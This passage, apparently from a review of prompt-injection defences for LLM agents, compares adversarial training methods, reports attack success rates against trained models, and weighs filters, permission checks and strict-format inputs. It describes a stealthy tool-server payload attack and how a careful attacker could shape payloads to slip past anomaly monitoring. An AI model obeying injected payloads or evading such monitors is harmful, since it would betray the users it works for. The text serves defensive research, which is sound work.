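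This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. He and colleagues measured coverage against only one family of attacks, and the collections also differed in size and sampling method.

#### How the trained agents held up

Ordinary training also made the agents less useful. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's payloads cut Llama's utility from 40.2% to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning reduced utility less, but it gives the same reward to an agent that abandons the user's task as to one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE's own training method gives more detailed feedback. For each word of the agent's output, it compares the word's probability if the agent had been told to ignore the payload with its probability if the agent had been told to follow it. It also rewards the agent for checking, before each tool call, whether the call serves the user's request. Both small models had slightly higher utility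 after this training than before it.

In tests on three models, TAP and the genetic search succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in at most 10% of the 40 pairs. Without the training, the genetic search succeeded in 92.5% of pairs on GPT-OSS-20B. However, a small 4-billion-parameter model wrote the payloads, and the choice of attacker model mattered a lot in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. The same genetic search beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of pairs, while the much stronger attackers used by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat the 70-billion-parameter version. A stronger attacker might also do much better against PIPETTE.

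### What filters can add

Filters are still useful alongside limits on actions because they stop different attacks. ROPE can stop a payment to an unknown account but not a phishing link in a permitted message. A filter on outgoing text could check such links against a list of known sites. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that filters on incoming text make attacks harder but can't guarantee protection.

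A fast pattern list could catch copied payloads and record attempts, while permission checks protect payments and passwords even when the list misses a payload. Because filters often raise false alarms, flagging suspicious text or restricting the agent's tools would usually be better than deleting the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so human approval is best kept for a few important ones.

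A client can also watch for changes in a tool server's responses. A weather server's temperatures change every day, but its responses normally have the same fields and similar lengths. If a remarks field that usually holds ten words suddenly holds 200, or contains a link for the first time, the client could hold the response back. This might catch a careless version of the stealthy update that Shen and colleagues describe. But a careful attacker knows what normal responses look like and could make a search favour payloads that resemble them.

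It would be safer to accept only data in a format too narrow to carry a payload. For some designs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on a model's reading of untrusted text only if it matches a strict pattern, such as a number. A weather client could likewise accept only temperatures, wind speeds and a fixed list of conditions from the server. Rewording a payload wouldn't help, because the pattern would describe what the client accepts instead of what an attack looks like. The server could still send false weather data in the accepted format.
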